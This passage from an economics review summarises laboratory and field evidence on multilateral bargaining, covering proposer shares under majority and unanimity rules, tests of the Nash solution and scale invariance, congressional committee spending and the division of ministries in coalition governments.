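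In an additional treatment with 24 students, the computer barred one randomly chosen member of each group from proposing. This person was in the same bargaining position as a failed proposer but had done nothing to annoy the others, who included them more often than they included failed proposers. This suggests that people leave failed proposers out to punish them, and not only because they overlook a vote they could win with a small share.

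Kim's experiment also tests whether proposers claim less than they could because they dislike inequality. With three players and unanimity, the first proposer's equilibrium share is 20%. A proposer who cares about both money and fairness should therefore claim between 20% and an equal third. But only 48 of 882 proposals gave the proposer less than a third.

| Players | Voting rule | Equilibrium share | Equal split within the coalition | Average share kept |
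|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Majority | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 7 | Majority | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 3 | Unanimity | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 7 | Unanimity | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

(The majority figures are for offers to a bare majority in the last five of 15 games. The unanimity figures cover all games. Both exclude rejected proposals.)

In all four cases, proposers kept slightly more than an equal share of whatever their coalition received, whether their equilibrium share was larger or smaller than that. Ochs and Roth found the same pattern with two players. The pattern suggests that proposers follow a rule of thumb, starting from an equal split and adding a small bonus for having made the proposal.

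Montero showed in 2007 that a dislike of inequality shared by all players is a poor explanation for proposers taking less than the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts, because in that model it increases the proposer's share. A responder who refuses an offer might be left out of the next deal, and people who hate being worse off than others will accept less to avoid that.

### Majority rule and unanimity

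*Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) compared majority rule with unanimity among 240 students in Bilbao. Groups of three divided 100 tokens. Each proposer was chosen by lottery, and after each rejected proposal there was a one-in-three chance that the talks ended and the players received fixed fallback payoffs.

When everyone's fallback was 20 tokens, the equilibrium proposals were (71, 29, 0) under majority rule and (42, 29, 29) under unanimity. The most common actual proposals were (60, 40, 0) under majority rule and (40, 30, 30) under unanimity. Under majority rule, 77% of first proposals passed, compared with 46% under unanimity.

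Under unanimity, a small increase in the proposer's demand greatly reduced the chance of agreement. The division (34, 33, 33) passed 85% of the time, (36, 32, 32) 57%, and (40, 30, 30) 38%. Miller and colleagues calculate that a player could expect about 26 tokens after a proposal was refused. A proposer therefore expected about 33 tokens from asking for 34 and about 32 from asking for 40. Under majority rule, a proposer's demand for 60 passed 85% of the time and was worth about 55 tokens.

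Responders who turned down 30 tokens lost money on average. Miller and colleagues point out that people make more mistakes when they lose less by them. Under unanimity, a responder gives up only about 7 tokens by refusing an equal split, while under majority rule a partner gives up about 22 by refusing half. However, the small loss from refusing doesn't explain an earlier experiment by Miller and Vanberg, in which delay reduced payoffs very little and 70% of first proposals still passed under unanimity.

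Miller and Vanberg (2015), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that larger groups reject first proposals more often. More people have to agree, many of them refuse anything below an equal share, and proposers in large groups ask for more relative to that share.

Miller and colleagues report experiments by Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman in which players could exchange messages before a proposal. Under majority rule, possible partners competed to be included, and proposers got more. Under unanimity, messages made the shares more equal and removed the costly delays. Real negotiators almost always talk, so experiments without communication probably underestimate the proposer's gain under majority rule and overestimate how often unanimity leads to delay.

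The Bilbao experiment also tests the Nash solution for three players. Under unanimity, the equilibrium gives each player, on average, their fallback plus an equal share of the remaining tokens, which is the Nash division for players who care only about tokens. With fallbacks of 0, 20 and 40, this is about (13, 33, 53). As predicted, players with better fallbacks received larger offers and earned more. But offers rose by only about half the difference in fallbacks. A fallback of 40 instead of 0 raised them by about 22 tokens, and a fallback of 60 raised them by about 31.

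Under majority rule, a good fallback can be a disadvantage because a proposer must offer more to win that player's vote. Proposers did leave out the player with the best fallback more often, but that player earned significantly less than the others only when the fallbacks were 0, 0 and 60.

All these players divided money that the experimenters had given them. In *Multilateral bargaining with subjective claims under majority vs. unanimity rule*, Merkel and Vanberg had groups earn the money by answering quiz questions. Under unanimity, every agreement fell between an equal split and one in proportion to the points each player had earned, and majority rule changed this pattern much less than expected. A rule of thumb for dividing money therefore depends on where the money came from, which none of the models include.

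### Bargaining without a set procedure

The best test of Nash's axioms is to let people bargain as they like. Alvin Roth and several co-authors ran such experiments with two players in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The players sat at separate terminals and could send any messages or proposals until a deadline. Crawford (2013) reviews these experiments in *Behavioural Economics*.

Two players divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its owner a 1% chance of winning a prize, which was $5 for one player and $20 for the other. By scale invariance, a player's chance of winning can serve as their utility, so the Nash solution is 50 tickets each and the size of the prizes should make no difference.

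When the players knew only their own prizes, almost all of them agreed on 50 tickets each. When both knew both prizes, the player with the $5 prize often asked for more than half and got it. Equal expected winnings would require giving that player 80 of the 100 tickets, and the average agreement was about halfway between that and an even split.

Another treatment used chips that players could later exchange privately for money. When players knew each other's prizes in chips but not in money, they went back to dividing the lottery tickets about equally. The two treatments offered the same strategies and the same chances of winning, so no theory based only on these could explain the difference. Crawford describes a ranking of fairness rules in which people prefer to equalise money if everyone can see how, then lottery tickets, then chips.

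These players weren't simply trying to be fair. When both players knew that only the one with the $20 prize knew both prizes, that player usually kept the information secret. Many of the others suspected a bad deal, but most settled for 50–50 anyway. Crawford argues that almost any division could be an equilibrium, as in Nash's demand game, and that a shared idea of fairness helps the players settle on one. Players disagreed more often when two ideas of fairness were available. Between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree, whereas every pair would agree under the Nash solution or in the alternating-offers game.

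This result undermines scale invariance as a description of behaviour, although an arbitrator might still want to adopt it. If people already have a division in mind before bargaining starts, proposing first also gives a player little room to change it. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, call it a recurring puzzle that people gain less from a strong bargaining position than the theory predicts.

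### Money for the home district

Laboratory experiments use students, small sums and strangers who will not meet again. Legislators bargain for higher stakes and have professional experience, but researchers can't control who proposes or see what would have happened after a refusal. Serrano expects field evidence to be hard to produce, because researchers would first have to check that real data fit the models' description of what each group can achieve.

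Brian Knight estimated the value of proposal power using the transport bills that the US Congress considered in 1991 and 1998. The House transport committee drafted these bills, which listed road and transit projects by district. Knight found that committee members obtained more project money for their districts than other members did, as one would expect if the right to draft the bill is valuable.

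However, members who care most about roads may seek seats on the committee, and their districts may need more projects. The committee also had dozens of members, who had to bargain among themselves before anyone else saw the bill. If the House had rejected it, the same committee would probably have written the next version. Knight's comparison therefore concerns people with a lasting right to propose, rather than people who go first and then pass the turn to somebody else.

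To account for differences in who joins a committee, Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler compared federal spending in the same member's district when that member did and did not hold a committee position (*Cardinals or Clerics?*, 2016). This comparison cancels out differences between districts that stay the same over time. They found that an ordinary seat on an important committee brought little extra money. Chairs of the subcommittees that write spending bills did obtain more for their constituents, but only from programmes that their own subcommittee controlled.

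This is good evidence that the gain comes from the position. A subcommittee chair is much closer to the single proposer of the theory than an ordinary committee member is, so the contrast between them fits the models. The gain could still come from powers other than proposing. For instance, agencies may direct money to a chair's district to protect their own budgets. A chair also keeps the position after a proposal is refused, so we can't infer from this finding how much a proposer would gain if the turn then passed to someone else.

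### Dividing the ministries

When no party wins a majority, one party, known as the formateur, usually takes the lead in forming a government. In the Baron–Ferejohn model, the formateur should get a disproportionately large share of the ministries. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol, and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, discuss studies of real coalition governments, which found that each party's share of the ministries roughly matched its share of the coalition's seats.

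The two predictions can differ widely. Suppose three parties have 45, 45 and 10 of the 100 seats in a parliament. Any two of them have a majority, so the small party is as useful a partner as either large one. If the parties are patient and equally likely to propose, the Baron–Ferejohn proposer gets ⅔ of the ministries and its partner gets ⅓, whatever their sizes. If a large party governs with the small one, proportionality would give the large party 82% and the small party 18%.

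In this example, a large party that leads the talks gets more under proportionality than it would as the Baron–Ferejohn proposer. A large share for the prime minister's party is therefore not by itself evidence of proposal power. The formateur is often the largest party, so the effect of proposing first is hard to separate from the effect of size.

In the laboratory, extra votes bring little benefit if they don't change which coalitions can win, according to the studies Miller and colleagues review. Real parties may differ because they regard their seats as a contribution to the government, as Merkel and Vanberg's subjects regarded their quiz points. Morelli's demand model offers a strategic explanation, because it can also lead to proportional shares.

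Ministries are also only part of what parties bargain over. A formateur might give its partners a proportional share of the posts but keep more control over policy, or take the ministries that matter most, and a simple count of posts would miss both. Partners can also bring the government down later, so a party that felt cheated could reopen the division, which the models treat as final. Cases in which a small party led the talks would be the most useful for measuring the value of going first, because proportionality and proposal power predict very different shares in those cases.
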